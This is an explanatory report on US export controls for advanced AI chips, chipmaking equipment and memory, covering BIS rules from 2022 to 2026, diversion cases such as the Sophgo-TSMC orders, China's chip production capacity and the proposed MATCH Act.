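# Security and export-control gaps in the US AI supply chain: where the most serious weaknesses lie

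## What the United States protects and the rules it uses

United States export controls on artificial intelligence limit who may receive advanced AI chips, the computers that contain them, and the memory and machinery used to make them. China is the main target. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the regulations. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS justified the controls on the grounds that developers train advanced AI models on these chips and that a state can use the models to improve weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. The agency also said that China wants the chips as part of an effort to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies.

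A leading AI system depends on its trained model and the research behind it as well as on chips, but export law hardly covers the model or the research.

### The supply chain

The chain begins with chipmaking equipment. The best-known example is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML makes all the EUV machines in commercial use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that US controls extend to these machines even though ASML is foreign.

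ASML's customers include foundries, factories that make chips to other companies' designs. The most important foundry for AI is TSMC of Taiwan. It makes the H100, a chip designed by the Californian company Nvidia and the usual yardstick for AI computing power. The University of Tübingen's *H100* page lists a TSMC manufacturing process called 4N and 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM is stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data, and the chip is of little use for AI without it. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron, make most of the world's HBM. An AI chip designed in the United States therefore depends on Dutch machines, a Taiwanese factory and memory that is often Korean.

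The United States is strongest in chip design. Nvidia has more than 90% of sales of graphics processing units (GPUs) for data centres, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026). Google, Amazon and AMD also design AI chips, as does Huawei in China. The research organisation Epoch AI tracks these five designers in its *AI Chip Sales* database and estimates that they account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity.

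Server makers such as Super Micro Computer, also Californian, mount the chips in machines, often eight to a server. Data-centre operators install the servers and either use the computing power themselves or rent it out. Control is much more dispersed at this stage because servers pass through resellers and cloud companies in many countries, whereas only a handful of firms make the chipmaking equipment, the memory and the best chips.

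AI developers use the data centres to train models. Training produces a file of model weights, the numbers the model has learned. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* lists five of the world's top developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. All five are American or have American owners. They also hold much of the last link in the supply chain, algorithmic insights, which are the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. Some of this knowledge is recorded in documents and code, and some is known only to employees.

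### How an export control works

BIS gets its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and exercises them through the Export Administration Regulations. Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the end user and the end use.

BIS gives each controlled item a code. Advanced AI chips are 3A090, and computers that contain them are 4A090. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory as 3A090.c. *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, summarises this change and others.

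BIS sorts destination countries into groups. The most important one here is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. It consists of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). China includes Hong Kong for this purpose. Macau is not in the group, so the chip rules name it separately.

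BIS restricts exports by end user as well as by destination. Since 2023 it has required a licence for advanced chips going to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. This includes a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence. It added 140 names in a single round in December 2024, according to the client briefing *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024). A listed company can get around the list by buying through an affiliate with a different name. BIS has written a rule to cover affiliates of certain listed companies but has suspended it. BIS has now extended the suspension beyond its original end date of November 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose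 Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2026).

Under end-use controls, an exporter may need a licence for goods it could otherwise ship freely if it knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will use them in a Chinese supercomputer or in a plant that makes advanced chips.

An exporter can still export an item that requires a licence if BIS and other agencies approve the application, which they review under a published policy. Under a "presumption of denial" they normally refuse, under a "presumption of approval" they normally agree, and under "case-by-case review" the outcome is open. Changing the policy can therefore open or close a market without changing the list of controlled items.

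Most of the manufacturing happens abroad, so the controls would achieve little if they stopped at the American border. BIS extends them chiefly through the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, a foreign-made chip is subject to US law if its maker used specified American technology or software, or a plant that relies on American equipment, as practically every advanced foundry does. BIS applies the version for advanced chips worldwide and kept that scope in its latest rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A second rule, *de minimis*, gives BIS authority over foreign products that contain more than a set share of controlled American content. US law also applies to resales. If a company in Malaysia resells a server to another company there, the sale is a "transfer (in-country)" and may need a US licence.

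### How the rules measure a chip

BIS decides which chips are "advanced" mainly by their total processing performance (TPP). The formula in the 2023 rule is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third, which is most of what an AI model does when it runs. The formula doubles MacTOPS because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS equals the speed on a datasheet, usually given in teraflops (trillions of floating-point operations per second). Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied.

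Nvidia's datasheet for the H100 lists 1,979 teraflops for 16-bit numbers. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros, but BIS counts only "dense" operations, which don't use the shortcut. The dense speed is half as high, about 990 teraflops, and multiplying that by the 16-bit length gives a TPP of about 15,800. The result is the same for 8-bit numbers, because the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long.

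The threshold for the strictest control is a TPP of 4,800, and an H100 has more than three times that. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also qualifies if its performance density (TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. Without this second test, a seller could offer small, efficient chips below the main threshold, and the buyer could make up for their lower performance by using more of them. BIS excluded chips under 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres, so the control does not cover most gaming graphics cards.

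Analysts usually estimate a country's or company's computing power in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak speed on dense 8-bit operations by that of the H100 and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI put the world's cumulative total at more than 15 million in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

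The two measures give nearly the same ratios for most chips but can diverge for newer ones. Del Sozzo and colleagues list Nvidia's B300 at 4,500 teraflops on 8-bit numbers and 14,000 on 4-bit numbers, about triple the speed rather than the expected double. Under Epoch AI's method, a B300 is worth about 2.3 H100s. BIS uses a chip's highest TPP at any bit length, which for the B300 is 14,000 × 4 = 56,000, about 3.5 times the H100's. Both measures also rely on published specifications. Real performance depends on other factors too, especially how fast memory can supply data, and BIS added a limit on memory bandwidth when it relaxed its policy in 2026.

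### The rules since 2022

BIS issued the first broad controls on 7 October 2022, covering advanced chips for China, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. The original chip test also considered how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, versions with slower connections that the test did not cover.

On 17 October 2023 BIS closed that loophole. It replaced the connection-speed test with tests based on TPP and performance density, added the headquarters test, and extended the licence requirement to more countries, including some in the Middle East. The memory controls followed in December 2024. In January 2025 *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added checks to help foundries establish whose chips they are making.

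The same month, in its last days, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, sorted countries into tiers, and put certain model weights under export control for the first time. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It put no replacement in force for a year and a half. In the meantime, companies in Singapore and elsewhere could buy advanced chips for their data centres without a licence, and Chinese companies could rent the computing power, as Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports.

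The United States then loosened the rules for China itself. On 15 January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved BIS license applications for Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to several conditions. The limit for this review is a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000, more than four times the level at which chips become controlled.

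BIS most recently tightened the rules with the interim final rule "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", which it released on 16 November 2026 and which took effect three days later. The rule requires a licence for large-scale renting by Chinese companies, adds destinations such as Malaysia and Singapore, and formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed it. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes that unusual wording as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

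### Legal, enforcement and security gaps

Controlled technology can reach a rival because the rules allow it, because nobody enforces them, or because someone steals it. It helps to distinguish these cases because their remedies differ.

A legal gap is a route to controlled technology that the rules permit or do not cover. Rented computing power was long the standard example. BIS had advised that the regulations do not cover a company supplying computing capacity, since it sends the customer no goods, software or technology. A Chinese firm that could not buy an H100 could apparently rent one in Malaysia. BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule already required a licence for chips exported "for" a Chinese company, including one that remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. *Controls In The Cloud* (Holland & Knight, 2026) reports that BIS wants companies that read the rule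 more narrowly to disclose their violations. If the agency's reading holds, some of these deals were illegal from the start, and the failure was in enforcement.

An enforcement gap is a route that the rules forbid but the authorities seldom detect, stop or punish. The usual form is diversion, which means sending an item to a buyer or country other than the declared one. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro, including its co-founder, over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China, including servers with Nvidia chips. The charges remain allegations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* traces such cases to a basic flaw in the controls, which depend on someone being able to check where a chip is and who is using it after the sale but provide no means of doing so.

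A company can buy chips legally and then divert them illegally. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud firm, could buy chips for data centres in Southeast Asia without a licence. Investigators are examining whether it diverted some of them to China, which would be a crime. BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List in November 2026.

A security gap is a weakness that lets someone steal or copy a model, or the research behind it, from the company that holds it. For example, an intruder could break into a developer's network and copy a model's weights. The developer may be slow to notice the loss because no goods cross a border and it still has its own copy.

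Public law protects model weights much less than it protects chips. The Diffusion Rule's control on model weights (4E091) never had any practical effect, and BIS deleted it in November 2026. Laws against computer intrusion and the theft of trade secrets still apply, but they punish the thief afterwards and do not set a standard for a developer's defences. Developers mostly decide for themselves how strong those defences should be. Export law places no requirements on a company that stores the weights of a leading model comparable to those it places on chip exporters. To get case-by-case review for a shipment of H200s to China, for example, an exporter must certify its sales figures, describe the buyer's security measures and submit the shipment to an independent laboratory for testing.

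## Chipmaking equipment, memory and foundry orders

Chinese companies design their own AI chips but depend on foreign suppliers to make them. Their factories use foreign machines, their engineers lay out circuits with American software, and their high-bandwidth memory (HBM) came mostly from South Korea until the United States restricted it. Huawei also obtained a very large batch of processors from TSMC, even though US rules had cut off its access to the foundry in 2020.

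### What older lithography machines can do

A standard formula in optics gives the finest pattern that a lithography machine can print on a silicon wafer in one exposure:

smallest half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in a row of parallel lines. Numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the optics can handle, and k₁ is a factor that skilled engineers can reduce to about 0.3. EUV machines use 13.5-nanometre light and have a numerical aperture of 0.33, so they can reach a half-pitch of about 12 nanometres. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the previous generation, use 193-nanometre light. The best of them use immersion, a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, to raise the numerical aperture to 1.35, which allows a half-pitch of about 43 nanometres at best.

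Chinese factories get past that limit by multi-patterning. They split the pattern for one layer of the chip across two, three or four exposures, each of which prints only some of the lines. SMIC, China's largest foundry, was selling "7-nanometre" chips by 2022 without a single EUV machine. (Such names denote a generation of manufacturing process and don't measure any part of the chip.)

Multi-patterning is expensive because it takes more machine time and produces more defects. A 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and a DUV factory has to repeat the dozen or so most critical ones, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. They estimate that a Chinese factory needs one and a half to two times as many machine hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. Each extra exposure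 must also line up almost perfectly with the ones before it, so more chips turn out defective. For SMIC's 5-nanometre process, they cite costs 40–50% above TSMC's and a yield (the share of chips that work) as low as 20%. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* gives a yield of about 40% for advanced chips made this way, compared with the usual 80%. It also quotes an analyst at the broker Bernstein who thinks Chinese chipmakers cannot shrink their circuits any further with the machines they have.

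A commercial foundry would lose customers at such costs, but SMIC can continue because Huawei has no alternative foundry and the Chinese state subsidises the industry.

### Controls on factories, not on the country

The Netherlands has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, whoever the buyer is. In an April 2026 report, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party credits this policy with leaving China unable to make 5-nanometre chips at scale.

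For most other equipment, the United States and its allies bar only the most capable models from all of China. They restrict the rest only for certain companies and factories, chiefly those that make advanced chips, so a Chinese factory that makes older "legacy" chips for cars and appliances can still buy it. But an immersion DUV machine bought for 28-nanometre chips can also make 7-nanometre ones, so the control depends on what the buyer does with the machine after delivery.

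Chinese chipmakers bought as much as they could while this legal gap stayed open. According to the committee, China's share of ASML's DUV sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024. In 2024 China spent $38 billion on products and services from the five main foreign toolmakers: ASML, Tokyo Electron of Japan, and the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. Five Chinese companies already under US restrictions were among those suppliers' top customers between 2022 and 2024. The Dutch government restricted top-end DUV machines in 2023 but did not extend its controls to more DUV and inspection tools until September 2024, which gave Chinese firms about two years after the first American rules to stockpile.

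Sales to China have since fallen. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that China accounted for 29.1% of ASML's total sales in 2025 and that the company expects about 20% in 2026. But Chinese factories still have the machines they bought. By one estimate in the Hindustan Times article, they have 340 or more DUV machines, over twice as many as at the end of 2023.

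Controls on individual factories are also easy to get around. In *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) describe two SMIC buildings joined by an enclosed overhead track that carries wafers between them. BIS had put one building on the Entity List for making advanced chips. The other officially made legacy chips and could import most tools freely. They found the same arrangement around Huawei, where an unlisted start-up called Pengjin was building its cleanroom across the street from PXW, a listed maker of advanced chips. They estimated that a network of factories tied to Huawei would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

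The satellite images and company records behind this account show that a legacy factory could easily share tools or wafers with a listed one, but they do not prove that this has happened. Sharing tools would turn a legal purchase into a violation, and American officials could rarely detect it. Inspections in China require the Chinese government's permission, can take weeks or months to arrange, and take place under escort by Chinese security personnel.

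The authorities also tend to act late. The House committee's report cites Huali Microelectronics, which was reportedly preparing a 7-nanometre line in Shanghai. Its factory was not on the Entity List as of April 2026, and the committee feared that Huali would have all its machines by the time governments agreed to restrict it.

American toolmakers also had a legal way to avoid some export controls, which was to sell from factories abroad. In 2024 Patel and colleagues reported that Lam could not ship a certain advanced etching chamber to China from its American factories but could sell the same chamber from Malaysia, as long as no Americans were involved. That December, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) targeted such sales by extending US jurisdiction to more foreign-made equipment.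 It exempted the Netherlands and Japan, the two most important foreign suppliers, on the understanding that they would run their own controls.

### Parts, upgrades and servicing

The American Enterprise Institute says that a DUV lithography machine needs specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML's engineers often do this on site in China. They also supply spare parts and software updates. Without this support, a factory's output would gradually fall.

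US law already bars American companies and citizens from servicing tools in China's advanced factories, but Dutch and Japanese law has no equivalent ban. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that ASML and Tokyo Electron can legally maintain machines in factories known to make advanced chips, including models they can no longer sell there. American toolmakers complain that this gap costs them business without depriving China of anything.

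Owners can improve old machines as well as maintain them. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese factories had upgraded older ASML machines with second-hand components, fitted by outside engineers. According to the House committee, which cites the report, the upgrades were enough to sustain 7-nanometre production of phone and AI chips without a new restricted machine. BIS had tried to prevent such improvements in December 2024 by restricting software that unlocks settings useful for multi-patterning, but Chinese engineers have reportedly written their own.

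These upgrades complicate the case for a ban on servicing because they show that Chinese firms can do some of the work without ASML. But the engineers still used ASML components, and replacing a part is much easier than rebuilding a light source or a lens. A ban would probably reduce output over months or years, but nobody outside ASML and its customers can say by how much.

### Memory

An AI chip needs fast memory as well as a fast processor. When a language model writes an answer, the chip has to read most of the model's weights from memory for each new word or part of a word, so a processor with slow memory spends most of its time waiting for data. HBM avoids this by carrying data out of its stacked dies through thousands of vertical wires at once.

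The stacks are hard to make. The manufacturer has to thin each die, drill and fill the vertical connections, and bond eight or more dies together. One bad die can ruin the stack. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron have spent more than a decade refining the process. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's main maker of this type of memory, started much later. The House committee wrote in April 2026 that CXMT had not reached mass production of HBM and that China had virtually no domestic supply.

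Chinese firms stockpiled foreign HBM before the December 2024 export controls. As they use up that stock, their output will depend on CXMT, and published estimates of its 2026 production range from about 2 million to about 7 million stacks. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so CXMT could equip about 250,000 to 875,000 of these chips that year if every stack went to Huawei and none failed in assembly.

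The difference determines which component is scarce. Huawei reportedly aims to have 1.6 million processor dies made in 2026, enough for 800,000 910C chips at two dies each. Those chips would need 6.4 million memory stacks. If CXMT makes 2 million, more than two-thirds of the dies will have no new domestic memory, and additional lithography machines will not help. If it makes 7 million, processors become the limit again. These figures would shift somewhat if Huawei's newer chips use a different number of stacks, as they may.

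CXMT has fared well under the equipment rules. According to Patel and colleagues, its memory process fell under the original 2022 controls, which applied to memory with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less. In 2023 BIS changed how it calculated half-pitch, which put the same process just above the limit. BIS changed the definition again in December 2024, basing it on cell size and density. But CXMT has stayed off the Entity List, unlike SMIC, Huawei and the flash-memory maker YMTC. If HBM is the real bottleneck, the tools CXMT buys for stacking and bonding may matter more than another DUV machine for SMIC.

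### Design software

Engineers design chips with electronic design automation (EDA) software, which places billions of transistors and checks that the circuit will work. Two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, and Siemens EDA, the US-based unit of Germany's Siemens, supply most of the world's chip designers, including those in China. Most of their sales to China are legal. In May 2025 BIS told the three suppliers that they needed licences to sell to China, but it withdrew the requirement about six weeks later during trade talks.

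Forbidden sales can still take place, as the Cadence case shows. Employees of the company's Chinese subsidiary sold design tools to China's National University of Defense Technology, a military university, on at least 56 occasions. BIS had put the university on the Entity List in 2015 because of supercomputers believed to support nuclear weapons research. The sales were made under another name for the university, Central South CAD Center, and some of the employees knew who the real customer was. In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls and to pay more than $140 million in criminal and civil penalties.

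This case is better established than most because Cadence admitted the facts. The sales continued for years after the listing, hidden by little more than an alias. Software is harder to take back than a machine because a customer can keep using a copy until the licence key expires, and may keep the designs made with it after that.

### How TSMC made processors for Huawei

Since 2020, foundries that use American technology have needed a US licence to make chips for Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying the company that year. In October 2024, researchers took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI processor, and found that TSMC had made its main computing die.

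The order had come from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with links to Bitmain, which makes bitcoin-mining machines. The House committee says Sophgo ordered the dies as its own product and then diverted them to Huawei. TSMC made about 2.9 million of them. Sophgo has denied any business relationship with Huawei, and no court has ruled on the matter. TSMC reported the discovery to the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, which BIS put on the Entity List in January 2025. TSMC has since faced a possible penalty of $1 billion.

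At two dies per chip, 2.9 million dies would be enough for about 1.45 million Ascend 910Cs. According to the American Enterprise Institute, Huawei reportedly shipped 800,000 Ascend accelerators in 2025, most of them containing dies made by TSMC. Huawei therefore probably got more AI processors through this one enforcement failure than all of China's factories had produced by then.

TSMC could have noticed that a bitcoin company's affiliate had ordered what looked like a large AI processor. A foundry receives the complete layout of a chip, so it can measure the die and estimate the number of transistors. But it cannot see where the chips go after delivery, and before 2025 it had no duty to treat such an order as suspect by default.

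### The foundry due-diligence rule

In January 2025 BIS introduced that assumption. Under the foundry due-diligence rule, BIS presumes that any logic chip made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process or a more advanced one is a controlled AI chip. The foundry has to treat it as such unless it can overcome the presumption in one of three ways:

- The designer has a trusted status. An "approved" designer is on a list that BIS maintains after vetting. An "authorized" designer is a company from Taiwan or a friendly country that meets certain conditions and usually has an application pending.
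- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other embargoed countries, and attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company that BIS has approved makes the same attestation. For chips without HBM, this route allows somewhat higher transistor limits in later years.

The foundry calculates the transistor count from the die's area and the density of the manufacturing process, so the designer cannot simply declare a low figure. For comparison, an H100 has 80 billion transistors.

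The House committee regards the transistor exception as a serious legal gap. A Chinese designer that is not on the approved list can design a chip with just under 30 billion transistors and no HBM, and have an allied foundry make it on a 14- or 16-nanometre process. The committee says such a chip can exceed the performance limits in the export rules. This is plausible, because transistor count is only a rough guide to speed. A designer can devote most of the transistors to the multiply-accumulate units that determine TPP, and a small, dense chip already falls under the strictest control at a TPP of 1,600. But without HBM the chip would be poorly suited to large models, so the exception is less useful to China than the Sophgo order was.

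BIS tightened the rule in November 2026. Foundries and packaging companies now need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips anywhere in the world if the designer is neither approved nor authorized. A Chinese company that sets up a front in a third country therefore gains less by having the chips delivered there. Morrison Foerster adds that BIS has narrowed the other ways of overcoming the presumption. The Korean reporter 이 (2026) writes in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that BIS has sharply cut back the fast track through approved packaging companies to stop Chinese orders placed through shell companies. The reporter adds that Samsung's foundry and Korean packagers may lose business as a result.

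The change also affects designers with no connection to China. A company can qualify as authorized only if it is headquartered in Taiwan or in one of two groups of mostly allied countries. Israel is in neither group, so Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli designers that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has not yet approved. Other designers have a little more time, because BIS (2026) had already moved the application deadline to 31 December 2026, and a company that applies by then can count as authorized for another 180 days. BIS is accepting comments on the new rule until 19 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

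It is harder to say whether the rule would have stopped Sophgo. It would have required TSMC to treat the order as suspect, and a Chinese designer could not have claimed authorized status. A large die made on a 7-nanometre process would also have had more than 30 billion transistors. But a foundry still relies on its customer's documents to establish who owns it and who will use the chips. BIS has to vet designers well and quickly, and a front company with a convincing address in an allied country remains a risk.

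### How many chips China can make

Estimates of China's chip production appear to conflict. The House committee says SMIC has yet to make advanced logic chips at production volume, and cites US officials who believed Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. The American Enterprise Institute forecasts that China's DUV machines will almost certainly be able to print millions of high-end dies in 2026.

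The two figures differ partly because they count different things. The committee's figure is for finished chips in 2025, while the institute's is for the capacity to print dies in 2026, and each Ascend 910C contains two dies. Huawei's 800,000 shipments in 2025 do not contradict the lower figure, since most of the dies came from Taiwan. Still, the committee seems to underestimate SMIC. Its own report describes Chinese factories that sustain 7-nanometre production, and by October 2024 Patel and colleagues believed that SMIC had processed tens of thousands of wafers for Huawei's AI chips.

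The institute bases its forecast on the number of machines. ASML shipped 129 immersion machines worldwide in 2024, and a 70% share would give China about 90. A machine exposing 275 wafers an hour nonstop would make 2.4 million passes a year, so 90 machines would make about 216 million. The institute concludes that this could support several million 7-nanometre-class wafers a year. Actual output will be far lower, because machines stop for maintenance and most of them make legacy chips.

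But Huawei needs only a small part of this capacity. A wafer has room for roughly 80 large processor dies, so at a yield of 20%, Huawei's target of 1.6 million dies would take 100,000 wafers. At about 100 exposures per wafer, that is 10 million passes, or roughly 5% of what the machines bought in 2024 could do in theory. So China probably already has enough lithography machines to make the dies. Low yields, shortages of other tools and especially a shortage of HBM are more likely to limit its output of finished chips. Even if Huawei meets its target, China will remain far behind the US-led chip industry. The institute puts China's current capacity at only 1–2% of that industry's.

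### The MATCH Act

Congress may soon replace much of the factory-by-factory approach. Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, in April 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the original bill would have banned sales of "chokepoint" equipment, including immersion DUV machines, to any buyer in China. It would also have restricted sales and servicing for every factory of SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei, including their subsidiaries and affiliates, so Huawei could no longer have obtained equipment by setting up a new company.

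The bill gives allies a deadline to adopt equivalent controls. If they refuse, the Commerce Department must extend American controls to their companies. The deadline has varied between 150 and 240 days. In June, Baumgartner (2026) offered a version in the House, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, that set it at 240 days with one possible extension of 60. This version would let the US government claim authority over foreign machines containing any controlled American content, rather than applying the usual 25% threshold. ASML's machines would qualify because their light sources come from Cymer, its Californian subsidiary. The June version would also exempt existing foreign-owned factories in China, and would itself expire after five years.

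As of 4 December 2026, the MATCH Act was not law but was close to passing. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Negotiators softened a provision that would have banned foreign companies from servicing restricted machines in China, so that the companies would instead need American permission.

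Supporters argue that a machine's capabilities matter more than the buyer's promises. The EUV ban has held for seven years because it covers the whole country and a customs officer can enforce it without knowing what happens inside a factory. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) reports the sponsors' concern that the five companies buy tools for older plants and later move them to advanced ones. A countrywide rule would remove the reason for such transfers and end the imbalance between American toolmakers and their Dutch and Japanese competitors.

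ASML and the Dutch government object to the cost. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales in China are at risk, and critics add that such revenue pays for the research that keeps Western toolmakers ahead. Patel and colleagues dismissed similar warnings in 2024 because toolmakers had just had two of their best years ever. But they also showed that Chinese stockpiling was the main reason for those profits, so their figures are weak evidence of what would happen under a ban that ended it. Current demand is a better argument against the warnings. ASML expects to be unable to fill all its orders in 2027 and 2028, and the bank JPMorgan estimates that the act would reduce its 2028 sales by about 10%, according to *ASML Aktie* (2026). That would hurt, but ASML could sell many of the machines elsewhere. Applied Materials and Tokyo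 Electron depend on China for a larger share of their revenue, so they have more to lose.

Buyers of ordinary chips could suffer as well. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics. Without new DUV machines, its factories could not expand that production, and prices would probably rise.

Allied governments resent having controls imposed on them as much as they resent the cost. Dutch Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said in November that his government was working to keep the act from passing, and the Dutch trade minister has rejected even the compromise on servicing. Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA* reports that the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, argued that allies should agree on export controls rather than impose them on one another. The United States could probably force ASML to comply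 by cutting off its American components, but it would then rely on a reluctant Dutch government to police the trade, and China could punish ASML for obeying. Under Chinese decrees adopted in 2026, foreign companies that break contracts to follow another country's sanctions could face heavy penalties.

The most serious objection is that a ban would speed up China's efforts to build its own machines. Chinese suppliers' share of the domestic equipment market has already grown from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, by Bernstein's estimate. If ASML had to leave, a Chinese competitor could hire its local staff and take its machines apart. Patel and colleagues reply that continued sales help China too, because Chinese factories install domestic tools beside foreign ones and calibrate them against the foreign tools' results. Beijing also subsidises its toolmakers whatever Washington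 does. A ban would give China more reason to develop its own tools, but its spending has so far achieved the least in lithography, where it still has no domestic immersion machine confirmed in volume production.

A ban on new machines alone would do little to limit China's AI chip production in the next year or two, because China already has far more DUV capacity than Huawei needs. Restrictions on servicing could limit it sooner. Under the softened bill, their strength would depend on how many licences BIS grants to ASML's engineers.

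## Chips sold with permission or through unenforced rules

Chinese companies want far more AI chips than China's factories can make, and they have bought many American ones without smuggling them. Since January 2026, BIS has considered licences for some powerful chips case by case, while weaker chips need no licence. For a year after May 2025, exporters were unsure whether they still needed a licence to sell even the best chips to a Chinese company's overseas subsidiary.

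### Licences for the H200

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. The policy also covers AMD's comparable MI325X. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory, so it counts as about one H100-equivalent. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) estimates that the H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20, previously the best chip that Chinese firms could buy legally.

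BIS's January rule attaches conditions to each sale. The exporter must certify that it will not delay American orders or take foundry capacity from them. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the quantity sold for use in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must disclose anyone who will use the chips remotely. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they go to China.

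The stop in the United States also lets the government tax the chips. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026) describes a presidential proclamation, issued the day after BIS announced its rule, that puts a 25% tariff on these chips when they enter the country. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but chips that arrive from Taiwan for testing are imported before they are exported. Khawam's *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (2026) notes that critics question whether the arrangement is legal.

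Khawam calculates that the volume cap would still let China buy nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents, about twice what analysts then expected Chinese factories to make in 2026. The conditions on buyers are hard to enforce. Tang and Tran point out that a buyer can move chips after import and that a shell company can hide the real user. BIS also needs the Chinese government's consent to inspect a data centre in China, as it does for a chip factory.

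### Approvals and deliveries

In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records that BIS normally keeps confidential. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, about a quarter, according to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

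All four companies are now on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Together they account for 31% of the approved chips, and Tencent alone accounts for 17%. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that only Tencent had been on the list since January 2025. The Pentagon added the other three in February 2026, withdrew them, and listed them again in June, after the approvals. The list does not itself prohibit exports, so BIS broke no rule by approving these sales, but it licensed a large order for Tencent after the Pentagon had linked the company to China's military. BIS was stricter with Alibaba, which had asked for about 950,000 chips.

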